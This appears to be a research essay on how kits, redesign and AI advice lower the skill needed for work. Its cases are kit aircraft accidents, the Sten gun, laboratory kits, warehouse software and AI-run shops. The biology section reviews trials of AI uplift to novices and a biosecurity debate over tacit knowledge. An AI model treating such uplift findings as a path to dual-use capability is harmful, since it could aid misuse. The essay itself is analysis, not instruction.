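| Event | Amateur-built | Similar aircraft | Amateur-built, fatal only | Similar aircraft, fatal only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
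| Engine or propeller failure | 23% | 14% | 15% | 9% |
| Loss of control in flight | 23% | 14% | 44% | 30% |
| Hitting the ground or an object | 12% | 18% | 14% | 25% |
| Failure of another system or part | 9% | 5% | 9% | 4% |

The NTSB found that structural failures were uncommon in the wings and bodies that kit designers had worked hard to simplify. Engines were a bigger problem. In 2011, one failed because of a badly installed coolant hose fitting, and another lost its oil because a misplaced hose clamp had worn through the supply line. Professionals make such mistakes too. In one accident, an engine that a certified mechanic had overhauled had loose or cross-threaded spark plugs. The NTSB recommended that builders document a test of the fuel system before an aircraft first flies, as Canada already required. This simple test can reveal a mistake while the aircraft is still on the ground.

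Loss of control has more to do with flying than with building. The pilots in these accidents had more total experience than pilots of similar factory-built aircraft, but less in the type they were flying, with a median of 61 hours compared with 152. More than half of the amateur-built aircraft in the 2011 accidents belonged to people who had bought them used. Fourteen accidents happened on a new owner's first flight in a used aircraft, and ten on the first flight of a newly built one. Loss of control is also a general problem in private flying, accounting for 44 percent of all deaths in fixed-wing general aviation from 2016 to 2025 (Walsh, 2026, *Loss of Control Leads GA Fatalities, NTSB Data Shows*).

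Kits don't seem to have affected safety much. Kit-built aircraft made up 80 percent of those that crashed in 2011 while still owned by their builders, and 79 percent of the finished aircraft that builders described in the survey. The comparison is rough because the survey was voluntary and kit-built aircraft may fly more hours.

The NTSB's accident figures for amateur-built aircraft are in line with those from Australia, where the ATSB's *Amateur-built aircraft Part 2* put the accident rate at about three times that of similar factory-built aircraft. Some writers think the official figures make amateur-built aircraft look too dangerous. Kitplanes found that almost a quarter of the "homebuilt" accidents recorded for 2014 involved other kinds of aircraft, but the NTSB had corrected such mistakes before its study. In an earlier article, Kitplanes counted accidents per aircraft and found a rate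 44 percent above that of the whole American fleet, or 15 percent after excluding aircraft with under 40 hours of flying time. Counting per aircraft favours amateur-built aircraft because they were about 10 percent of the general aviation fleet but flew only 4 percent of the hours.

A newer study, *Static Rate of Failed Equipment-Related Fatal Accidents in General Aviation* (2025), is less reassuring about workmanship. It examined fatal accidents from 1989 to 2023 that began with an equipment failure. Amateur-built aircraft had twice as many of these accidents as expected from the record of factory-built aircraft. The airframe failed most often, in 36 percent of cases, and 55 percent of those failures involved a builder or manufacturer error.

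This finding and the NTSB's finding about structures could both be right, although they seem to conflict. Structural failures may be rare overall even if bad workmanship causes many of them. The newer study covers a much narrower group of accidents, selected by searching reports for terms such as "fatigue", "corrosion" and "separated". Those terms would pick up a wing that came off but might miss an engine that stopped because of a loose hose.

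Fatal accidents in amateur-built aircraft have fallen since the NTSB's study. EAA (2026) reports 29 in the year to September 2025 and describes this as part of a fall of more than 25 percent in a decade. The size of the fall depends a lot on the starting year, as AviationPros' *Amateur-Built Aircraft Accident Totals Drop to Historic Lows* gives totals of 51 for 2014 and 40 for 2015. The EAA says that people are also flying more hours. If so, the rate of fatal accidents has fallen faster than the number.

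### The Sten gun

After the evacuation from Dunkirk in 1940, Britain urgently needed weapons. It had no adequate submachine gun of its own and was buying expensive Thompsons from the United States. A member of the Ordnance Board, quoted by War History Online, said the most important thing was to get some acceptable gun into production as quickly as possible. In early 1941 the Royal Small Arms Factory at Enfield quickly developed a prototype of the Sten based on captured German guns, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Sten Gun*. More than 4 million Stens were made. Other governments, including those of the United States and the Soviet Union, also adopted simplified submachine guns during the war.

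A Sten took five and a half hours to make and cost about $10, compared with $70 for a Thompson, according to HistoryNet. Some of the saving came from the Sten being a cruder weapon, not only from clever design. Without a labour time for the Thompson, it is hard to say how much work the simpler design saved.

Precision machine tools were scarce in Britain, so the designers of the Sten gun chose parts that very modest workshops could make. People worked on them in stables, lofts and private homes, and the government divided other work among hundreds of small firms. Specialists still made a few precision parts, such as the barrel. According to American Rifleman, using so many subcontractors left Enfield's own machinery free for other urgent work. Lines Bros., a toy company, was one of the largest producers and made about a million Mark III Stens.

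Production at a Canadian factory suggests that the Sten's design reduced the need for machinery more than the need for skill. About 3,500 of the factory's 5,500 employees in 1943 were women, and many were probably new to the work, since it offered several times what a maid earned. The factory made 100,000 Stens, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia, but also at least 810,000 conventional rifles. A well-equipped factory could evidently employ newcomers to make the more difficult weapon too, so the Sten's simple design mattered most where there was no such factory.

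The quality of Sten guns varied with the subcontractor. Military Times reports that some jammed or were very inaccurate, and that worn ones could start firing automatically if someone handled them roughly. The Canadian guns were somewhat more reliable because their makers took more care. Better workmanship could not solve every problem, because the Sten's design also made it fail mud tests. Australia kept its own rival gun as the army's standard.

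Simplification could also go too far. The owner of a Mark III had to throw the whole gun away when its barrel wore out, whereas the earlier Mark II could take a new barrel. Small Arms Defense Journal says the Mark III did worse than the Mark II in tests and that production soon stopped. An army that needed guns immediately could accept these faults more easily than a private customer.

### When a part doesn't fit

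The table compares the three products. The development times for furniture and aircraft are rough guesses.

| | Flat-pack furniture | Kit aircraft | Sten gun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill left to the builder | Identifying parts, turning screws | Riveting, installing the engine, checking the work | A few simple operations in each workshop |
| Where the rest went | Furniture designers and factory machine setters | Kit designers and factory workers | Gun designers, specialist suppliers and inspectors |
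| Time to develop the design | Months, using standard fasteners | Years | Months, starting from existing guns |
| If a part doesn't fit | The buyer asks for another | The builder repairs or reorders it | An inspector rejects it or sends it back |

Of the three, the aircraft leaves by far the most work to the builder, partly because the law requires it. Without the 51 percent rule, kit makers could presumably do much more of the work themselves, although the builder would then be buying a nearly finished aircraft. The Sten was the quickest to develop relative to its difficulty, but its designers could copy ideas from a working gun, and its customer would accept a poor one. An AI in a hurry would probably also do better to simplify an existing product than to invent a new one.

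Cabinetmakers, gunsmiths and people who build aircraft from plans all know how to make a bad part fit. Redesign makes that skill unnecessary most of the time, so a novice who gets a bad part is often helpless. Advice could be especially useful then, and kit builders already ask the manufacturer, other builders and the EAA's volunteer counselors for it. An AI that could see a rivet hole slightly too close to the edge of a wing skin might tell the builder at once whether the hole was safe. If it wasn't, the builder would still have to order another skin and wait for it.

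## Laboratory biology: ready-made kits and a trial of AI help

Biologists also work from kits, but theirs need little assembly. A laboratory kit is usually a box of liquids and plastic tubes that the manufacturer has prepared so that the user has less to measure, mix and judge. One of the few large randomized trials of AI advice to novices doing physical work took place in a biology laboratory.

### What comes in the box

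Forty years ago, a technician who wanted clean DNA from a blood sample typically weighed out chemicals, made up the solutions, and drew one layer of liquid off another without disturbing the boundary between them. The usual kit today contains ready-mixed solutions and a small tube with a membrane inside. The DNA sticks to the membrane while everything else washes through. The membrane removes the need for a steady hand, much as the drill jig's sleeves did, and the manufacturer's chemists measure the chemicals for thousands of customers. The technician still has to measure the sample, keep the tubes in order and notice when a result looks odd.

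Standard plastics removed other tasks. Disposable tubes arrive sterile, so nobody has to wash and sterilise glassware. Manufacturers also space the wells in plastic plates identically, so the eight tips of a single pipette, a hand-held device that measures and moves small amounts of liquid, can fit a row of wells in almost any maker's plate.

Many laboratories no longer sequence DNA themselves. They send a tube of DNA to a company and get back a computer file. This moves the job to the company without making it easier, just as a quick-build aircraft kit moves some of the building to the factory.

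Home pregnancy tests show how far redesign can go. In the 1970s, users of early tests mixed urine with chemicals in a test tube and left the tube undisturbed for two hours. In a modern test, the chemicals are already dried onto a strip that draws the urine along by itself. One line gives the result. A second line appears only if the urine has flowed properly, so a user who doesn't see it knows to throw the test away. This error-proofing misses some mistakes, such as reading the strip too late.

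The Lovepost describes a single teaching device for simple genetics experiments. It has a hot area and a cold area, and it replaces an incubator, a heat bath, ice and a thermometer.

Manufacturers develop kits for procedures that many laboratories repeat, because the development cost has to be spread over many uses, just as a die is only worth making for a long run of brackets. An experiment that nobody has done before has no kit, but researchers can often use kits for its routine steps.

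### The same technique in different laboratories

For *The dissemination, standardization and routinization of a molecular biological technique* (1998), the sociologists Jordan and Lynch interviewed scientists, managers, technicians and others who used the polymerase chain reaction, a standard way of copying DNA, in science, medicine, industry and forensic work. In many places the technique was a stable product with standard uses, but it was also "a highly flexible and often problematic procedure". Whether it was stable or problematic depended on the materials and the organisation around it. Kits have improved since then, so a similar study today might find fewer problems.

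Laboratory protocols are written instructions that list the ingredients, equipment and steps. According to Lynch (2002), in *Protocols, practices, and the reproduction of technique in molecular biology*, biologists and sociologists both know that protocols do not describe exactly what people do at the bench. Lawyers also know this, and Lynch examines criminal cases in which defence attorneys questioned forensic technicians about the difference between the protocol and the work.

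Sometimes anyone can follow the missing detail once somebody points it out. Two teams of cancer researchers could not get matching results, even after they agreed to use the same equipment, materials and methods. Emails and phone calls didn't help. When scientists from both teams worked side by side, they discovered that one laboratory stirred its cells gently and the other shook them hard. An AI watching both benches might have spotted this much sooner.

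Skowronek, Nawalgaria and Mann (2025), in *Multimodal AI agents for capturing and sharing proteomics laboratory practice*, describe an AI agent that could help with such problems. It analyses video and speech from the lab bench and links them to written protocols. The team built it because researchers in their field, the study of proteins, learn much of their expertise through practice and rarely write it down.

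### The argument over tacit knowledge

Governments care how much skill biology requires because people could misuse it. The secretariat of the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, wrote in a background paper that kits and other resources make it easier for less skilled people to do work that once required significant training. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* argues that this view overlooks skills people learn only by trial and error or by working beside an expert.

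*Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014) uses the sociologist Harry Collins's distinction between three kinds of tacit knowledge. "Weak" tacit knowledge could be written down but hasn't been, like the cancer researchers' stirring. "Somatic" knowledge is in the body, like a feel for the pipette. "Collective" knowledge develops when experts from different fields work together. An AI adviser could plausibly supply much of the weak kind and perhaps some of the collective kind, since it can draw on many fields at once. It could at most coach someone who is learning the somatic kind.

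Jefferson and colleagues also draw on Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Kathleen Vogel, who studied the American and Soviet weapons programmes and concluded that know-how and the way an organisation works are important barriers, and that access to materials and information does not remove them. Most of that history predates modern kits, so it is better evidence that experienced teams mattered in the past than that they will always matter as much.

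More recent evidence comes from iGEM, a competition in which student teams design and build biological systems. The teams usually get considerable guidance from senior academics, and the students with biological training tend to do the central laboratory work. One student planned to split time between computer modelling and the laboratory but gave up on the laboratory after a few weeks, because the project was too short to learn the basics and then use them. Amateurs had similar trouble at a community laboratory in Manchester, where the more experienced members said it had taken them weeks to learn to use a pipette properly.

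Jia, Bostock and Mak take the opposite side in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026). They estimate that basic manual skills take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They write for SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and base their estimates on their team's laboratory experience, not on measurements.

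Both sides cite iGEM. Jia and colleagues point out that 7,500 students enter each year, which suggests that basic skills are not rare or especially hard to learn. Jefferson and colleagues point to the teaching and teamwork the students need. These observations are compatible, and the estimates for pipetting also agree, because the amateurs in Manchester took weeks too. The two sides disagree about how much work needs only the basic skills. Revill and Jefferson take a middle position, that information technology has partly eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge.

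Participants in a workshop held by Jefferson and colleagues compared biology to aircraft engineering. They argued that aircraft consist of well-understood parts, but that doesn't mean any member of the public can build one and run an airline with it. The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds because amateurs do build aircraft, though it typically takes them years.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

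In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site tested AI advice in a trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet plus the leading AI models of the time (77 people). Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks, including three core tasks. The main question was how many people would complete all three core tasks. Scientists who did not know which group a sample came from judged the results.

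The table combines figures from the paper and from Active Site's own summary.

| Share who succeeded | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Easiest core task | 69% | 55% |
| Second core task | 18% | 12% |
| Third core task | 16% | 18% |
| Accurate pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Additional task | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The easiest core task came closest, and the AI group also completed it about six days sooner.

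In the warm-up, about four in five novices learned to pipette to the required accuracy without a teacher, and nearly as many did so without AI. This bears on the argument about tacit knowledge, because it supports the estimate that people can learn basic manual skills in weeks. Hong and colleagues had also expected the easiest core task to be harder, because scientists traditionally learn it from a mentor.

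### What nine successes can show

Only nine people completed all the core tasks, four with AI and five without. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, that group would have been slightly ahead. The numbers were low partly because people had to succeed at all three tasks. Someone with an even chance at each of three independent tasks would have a one in eight chance of completing them all.

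A trial's power is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if that effect exists. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish, which would roughly triple the odds of finishing. With about 75 people in each group, the trial would have had 90 percent power to detect that difference.

Because so few participants finished, the trial was much less informative than one of the same size with higher completion rates. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, nine or ten people in the AI group would have succeeded instead of five, and the trial would have had a 36 percent chance of finding a significant difference. If AI had tripled the odds, about thirteen would have succeeded, and the chance would have been 73 percent. So the trial would probably have detected the effect its designers were looking for, but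 it could easily have missed a doubling.

The main result is also uncertain. The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting the rate by about three quarters, leaving it unchanged, or more than doubling it.

Intermediate steps give more information because more people reached them. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, the share of people who completed the step was larger in the AI group than in the group without AI. Using a statistical model, they estimated an 81 to 96 percent probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. With another model that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI would make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose the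 pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a significant result on the main question would have been.

### Advice for a job nobody had simplified

The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and ready-made materials, but the task descriptions gave only the goal. They had to find a method, learn to use the equipment, and choose materials from a stock list that included things they didn't need. A kit for a routine procedure, by contrast, comes with the right materials, already measured, and a numbered list of steps.

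Under these conditions, most novices were still far from finishing after eight weeks with AI advice. This is evidence against relying on instruction alone, at least with the models of 2025. But the internet group also had instruction, including videos, so the trial measured what AI added to other advice. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show how to move your hands. Hong and colleagues suggest that augmented reality might help for the same reason, and some of the headset experiments with assembly and welding support this.

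The participants did not always use the AI well. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, so the AI advised them without images of their work. But people who used the AI more, or sent it more pictures, were not clearly more successful at the easiest core task. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to rate the AI as less helpful, while the group without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

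Some of the advice was also wrong. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports a reanalysis of the participants' conversations and notebooks by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. One task began with planning that people could do entirely on a screen, and the AI models often got it wrong. According to the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group passed this stage, but the notebooks showed that only 29 of them then used a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 succeeded.

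Of the people with a workable plan, 41 percent succeeded. If all 56 had had one, the same number of successes would have been a rate of 21 percent. Lack of manual skill was therefore a smaller obstacle than it first seemed. The people who got the plan right may also have been more careful at the bench, so better advice might not have brought everyone else up to 41 percent.

AI helped much more when the whole task was on a screen. A separate study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four question sets that experts also answered. The AI models often did better alone than with a novice, which suggests that the novices sometimes asked the wrong questions or ignored good answers. In a laboratory, the results would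 depend on the novice's manual skill as well as on how well the novice used the AI.

None of these studies varied the kit and the advice separately. Researchers could do so in a harmless classroom experiment. Some novices would get an open storeroom and others a box of measured materials, and half of each group would also get an AI adviser. If the AI helped the storeroom group a lot but the box group hardly at all, that would suggest it was mainly making the choices that a kit designer would otherwise make.

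### Newer models

The models in the trial are more than a year old, and newer ones are far better. The best model released during the trial came too late for most sessions. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make the planning mistakes they had identified, and that these models handle badly written questions better. The trial therefore doesn't show much about what AI advice can do now. It also doesn't refute the tenfold estimate for AI-directed labour, which assumes much more capable AI.

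Active Site says it intends to repeat the trial, but published laboratory trials of 2026 models with novices are hard to find. Hong and colleagues describe earlier hands-on studies as rare and either short or very small (ten people or fewer). For now, the evidence on current models comes mostly from surveys and from tests without novices.

Professional scientists still seem to get less help from AI in the laboratory than at the desk, even though they use it heavily, according to a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that Hall describes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. These scientists already have the manual skills that novices lack, so missing skill can't be the whole explanation. Experiments also take time, and planning them well doesn't make cells grow faster.

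Laboratory workers also have to interpret results. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces a test of 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data, because real laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. An adviser that could read such data reliably would help a novice, who may not recognize a failed experiment.

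Deciding what to do next is harder. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records a real laboratory had at 20 decision points and compared their choices with the laboratory's. The best two agents met about 41 percent of the criteria. They interpreted the earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. An experienced biologist working with such an agent might give the hint without thinking about it, but a novice wouldn't know to give one.

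## Software and AI that direct workers: warehouses, shops and a café

Software in a large warehouse has usually chosen the methods and materials before a worker starts, whereas the novices in the laboratory trial had to choose their own.

### One order through a warehouse

When a customer orders a mug and a paperback, the warehouse software finds a bin that holds each item, chooses a workstation for the order and sends robots to bring the right shelves. *Robotic warehousing operations* (Barnhart, Jacquillat and Schmid, 2024) treats these decisions as one large planning problem. Its program is designed to complete as many orders as possible without overloading the workers or filling the aisles with robots.

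When the shelf arrives, a screen shows the picker which bin to reach into. The picker takes out the mug, scans its barcode and puts it in a plastic tote. Conveyors carry the totes to a wall of cubby-holes, where another worker scans each item and puts it in the hole for its order. Once the mug and the book are both there, a screen on the other side of the wall shows a packer what the order contains and which box to use, and a machine dispenses the tape.

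The scans are a form of error-proofing. Scanning the mug instead of the shelf label also catches a picker who has reached into the wrong bin.

| Change to the workplace | What the worker no longer has to do |
|---|---|
| Barcodes on the products | Tell similar products apart |
| A label on every bin | Remember where things are |
| Standard totes | Work out how to carry and stack odd shapes |
| Robots that bring the shelves | Find the way around the building |
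| Box size shown on a screen | Judge what will fit |

By Kirsh's test, a perfect adviser could replace the barcodes, labels and screen, but not the totes or robots. Information therefore accounts for a good part of what makes warehouse work easy, and for much more than it does with the drill jig. The warehouse also gets most of its barcodes free, because manufacturers print them on the packaging.

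The Wall Street Journal reported in 2016 that Amazon could train new warehouse workers in as little as two days, compared with up to six weeks in a traditional warehouse. The six weeks probably covered a broader job, as the lens grinders' sixty months did. Some warehouse jobs, such as driving a forklift, still take skill and practice. A US Senate committee that investigated Amazon concluded that the company rushed workers through safety training for industrial trucks, so some felt unqualified to drive them.

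### When packers choose a different box

At the warehouses of Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, software showed packers on a screen which items to put in which box and in what order, aiming to leave as little empty space as possible. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8 percent of packages.

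Sun and colleagues distinguish two reasons why packers departed from the software's plan. Sometimes the packer had information the software lacked and had a better solution. A packer can see, for example, that a padded coat will squash. At other times the packer could not carry out the plan exactly, or didn't want to. Fitting six objects into the smallest box that will hold them can be a puzzle, and using a bigger box avoids the trouble.

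The team then wrote a program that predicted which packages people would move to a larger box and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. They randomly assigned orders to the old program or the new one. Among the packages the new program targeted, the share that packers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5 to 23.8 percent, and average packing time fell by 4.5 percent. The new program presumably wasted some cardboard on packages that packers could have fitted into the smaller box with more time.

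The old instructions were correct in theory but required too much of the people following them, and requiring less made the work faster. An AI could make this kind of change without any tooling, but it would need records of earlier packages to learn from, which a one-off job doesn't have.

Managers don't always follow software either. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a field experiment on a system that tells shops when to restock, found that store managers delayed orders the system recommended and rushed to place orders it hadn't. At Amazon, new software checks staffing every few minutes and picks out workers to move to busier parts of the building. Warehouse managers have been overriding, disabling or dodging it, and the company plans stricter enforcement, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026), which summarises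 reporting by Business Insider. The Alibaba study suggests some caution, because strict enforcement would also stop people from overriding the software when they know better.

### Pace and injuries

Robots that bring shelves to pickers save them a lot of walking, but also make it possible to pick without pausing. *Human-Centric Order Picking* describes the pickers in such warehouses as the bottleneck. They stand in one place doing intense, repetitive work, which often harms their physical and mental health.

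The fullest account of the problem is the Senate HELP Committee's *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the committee's majority staff under Senator Bernie Sanders. It describes how Amazon measures the number of tasks warehouse workers do in an hour, the time they take on each task, and the time they spend off task. The committee calculated that Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30 percent more injuries than the industry average in 2023, and that in each of the previous seven years Amazon's workers were nearly twice as likely to get injured as workers in the rest of the industry. The second gap is larger mainly because the industry average includes Amazon, which employs so many warehouse workers that its injuries raise the average.

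Amazon replied that it compares its warehouses with those of employers that have more than 1,000 workers because the buildings in that comparison average 1,400 workers. It says that between 2019 and 2023 its rate of injuries needing more than first aid fell by 28 percent, and its rate of injuries that kept people off work for at least a day fell by 75 percent. Deliveries got faster over the same period, so Amazon concludes that speed can't be causing the injuries.

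Amazon's own explanation weakens that argument. In the same reply, it says deliveries got faster because it moved products closer to customers and cut out steps. If so, the trend doesn't show what happens to a picker who has to pick faster. Amazon also compares its injury rate of 6.3 with an industry average of 9.7, but those figures are for courier and express delivery, not for its large warehouses.

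Two internal studies deal more directly with the pace of work. During the pandemic, Amazon temporarily gave workers more time off and stopped disciplining those who missed their speed requirements. Amazon's Project Soteria team found that both policies lowered the risk of injury and asked to make them permanent. Leaders refused because productivity might suffer, according to ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns*. Amazon says its economists later judged the analysis flawed. That is possible, since much else changed in warehouses in 2020, but the company also had a reason to prefer that conclusion.

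The other study, Project Elderwand, worked out how many picks a person could make before the risk of back injury became too high, and found that workers regularly went over that limit. The committee and Amazon agree that the short breaks the company tried had no effect on muscle and joint injuries. The committee thinks Amazon should then have capped the number of picks, but Amazon disagrees.

A Washington state judge ruled in 2024, after six weeks of testimony, that the state had not shown Amazon's pace of work to be hazardous. Amazon says the ruling was upheld on appeal. The committee's case seems strong on how many workers are injured but less certain on how many of those injuries are due to the pace. Injured workers were probably more likely to come forward for its 135 interviews, but the injury rates come from Amazon's own records.

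Software can also make the work physically easier. Amazon says its programs now direct people to bins between shoulder and mid-thigh height, and that this cut the cumulative force on the lower back by an average of 5 percent and on the shoulder by 7 percent. The gains are small, but the workers did not have to learn to lift differently.

Short training also makes it cheaper for a company to replace workers who leave. The New York Times reported in 2021 that annual turnover among Amazon's hourly workers was about 150 percent before the pandemic, which means each job changed hands roughly every 35 weeks on average. Ford's turnover in 1913 was much higher, at 370 percent.

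### A shop with an AI manager

Warehouse software assigns tasks inside a business that people designed and run. In 2026 the startup Andon Labs tried giving AI agents control of nearly a whole business. An agent called Luna, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, opened a gift shop in San Francisco in April. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card, a phone line, internet access and the security camera feeds. Luna chose the products, prices and decor.

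The AI hired people for physical work. blooloop's *Andon Market* describes how it found painters on Yelp, gave them instructions over the phone and paid them when they had finished. It also found a contractor to build the furniture and put up shelves. To staff the shop, it held video interviews of five to fifteen minutes and offered jobs to about half the applicants, according to RetailWire. It turned down computer science and physics students because they had no retail experience, according to Blockchain News' *Luna AI Runs A Retail Store*.

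Luna therefore paid people who already knew how to paint a wall instead of talking a novice through it, which is the better choice for a one-off job according to the break-even formula. The shop shows that an AI can find and hire skilled people in a city with plenty of them, but not whether the AI's advice could replace their skill.

People at Andon Labs also helped run the "AI-run" shop. They helped with the lease and permits, which Luna sometimes struggled with, according to SFist. They formally employ the staff and guarantee their pay. Luna told Sherwood News that a member of the lab approves certain financial matters and that major decisions, such as changing the opening hours, go to a human board.

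Luna's worst mistakes were in managing the staff. It failed to schedule anyone for opening day, then got one of its new employees to come in at the last minute. Later, one worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but had lost track of it. It only issued warnings and arranged extra training until Andon Labs told it to look up its rules and reconsider whether the worker was a good fit. It then recommended dismissal, which people at the lab reviewed and carried out.

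Luna was a very different boss from Taylor's man with the watch. One of its employees told Pirate Wires (2026) that it was the easiest job he had ever had, and called Luna "a damn near non-entity". He was more worried that the shop wasn't making money. Good Morning America reported early on that the shop had sales of $2,000, against $15,000 spent on stock and rent of about $7,500 a month. In September, the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) still described the shop as having no customers.

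### Eggs for a café without a stove

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026 under another agent, Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini. *The barista is human* (Brooks, 2026) reports that Mona set up electricity and internet contracts, obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers. The baristas made and served the coffee. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, joked that "there's no API for a coffee maker", meaning no connection that lets a program operate one (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*).

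In the first week, Mona ordered 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. The staff said they couldn't cook them, and when Mona suggested the high-speed oven, they replied that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes were going bad too quickly, so Mona ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for the sandwiches. The baristas put the oddest deliveries, including 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves, on a shelf visible to customers, which they called the "Hall of Shame". These details come from Andon Labs' own account, which Willison (2026) quotes in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*.

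Ordering bread was a more regular problem. On some days Mona ordered far too much, and on others it missed the bakery's deadline and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Andon Labs thinks the likely cause is the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. When an old order drops out of the window, the agent has no memory of placing it.

The AI's job needed error-proofing more than the baristas' did. An order form that always showed the current stock and the kitchen equipment would help Mona as Shingo's dish helped the people fitting springs. Somebody could write one in an afternoon, and it might have prevented the mistakes with the napkins and the eggs.

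Until then, the café relied on the baristas to notice mistakes. Anyone could have told Mona there was no stove, but a novice might have tried cooking the eggs in the oven. An AI that directs novices misses some of the corrections that experienced staff offer without being asked.

Other people also had to deal with the mistakes. Mona sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" when it tried to change an order. It sent the police a sketch of a street it had never seen with its application for outdoor seating, and they returned it for revision. Willison objects that this takes time from people who never agreed to be in the experiment, and thinks a person should check any action that affects outsiders.

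The café passed an inspection by the Swedish labour authorities, according to Petersson, even though Mona often messaged the baristas outside working hours. According to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026), by November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many days the AI cost at least as much to run as the café took in. The low sales may have more to do with competition and the novelty wearing off than with how the AI directs its staff. Stronger models have also come out since April, and a better memory would remove several of Mona's faults.

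Petersson says the agents do best in the simplest businesses, and that the vending machine Andon Labs started with is still among the best. A vending machine is a shop already redesigned so that each product has its own slot, the machine takes the money, and there are no staff to schedule.

### Instructions for every movement

In *The Shadow Boss*, Lee (2026) considers what would happen if an AI told people how to move their hands, which neither Luna nor Mona did. The paper is conceptual, and its scenarios are based on existing technology and earlier research. In them, an AI agent hires someone and sends a stream of small commands to their headset, such as "turn this valve" or "walk to this marker", without explaining the purpose. Lee argues that this would reduce the worker to a "biological actuator", a part that moves when software sends it a signal.

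AI agents can already search for people and book them through Rentahuman.ai, a platform that launched in February 2026. Tens of thousands of people signed up within 48 hours. That figure reflects how many were curious or wanted work, but not how much work the agents had for them.

Lee worries that workers who never plan anything under such arrangements may lose the ability to plan, which is deskilling in the other sense of the word. Lee also worries that a headset could hide a warning sign from its wearer, and that the worker may get the blame if an instruction leads to harm, because the law can't hold an AI responsible. The last worry seems the best founded, since it doesn't depend on new technology. Someone who follows a bad instruction sent by text message could also be blamed.

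The comparison with an actuator is less convincing for skilled work. A motor turns a shaft by the angle it is given, but Alibaba's packers could not always fill a box as instructed. Turning a valve is easy to command because an engineer has already given the valve a handle and a stop, but most of the work at the drill press can't be commanded that way. Hiding the purpose of the work from workers would also disadvantage the AI. Mona's staff caught its mistakes partly because they knew what the ingredients were for.

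Companies already sell AI guidance through glasses and phones to field technicians, who repair equipment at customers' sites. No published trial from 2026 seems to measure how much faster or better these technicians work with it. The tests of the welding helmet and the servo-drive tablet remain the closest recent evidence, and both took place away from ordinary production.

Older figures for headsets in industry often come from demonstrations. In a much-cited example from Harvard Business Review in 2017, a General Electric technician wired a wind turbine's control box in the usual way, then again with step-by-step instructions in a headset, and performed 34 percent better with the headset. Because the same person did the same job twice, practice may explain some or all of the improvement. The technician already knew how to strip a wire and tighten a terminal, so the headset only had to show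 where each wire went.
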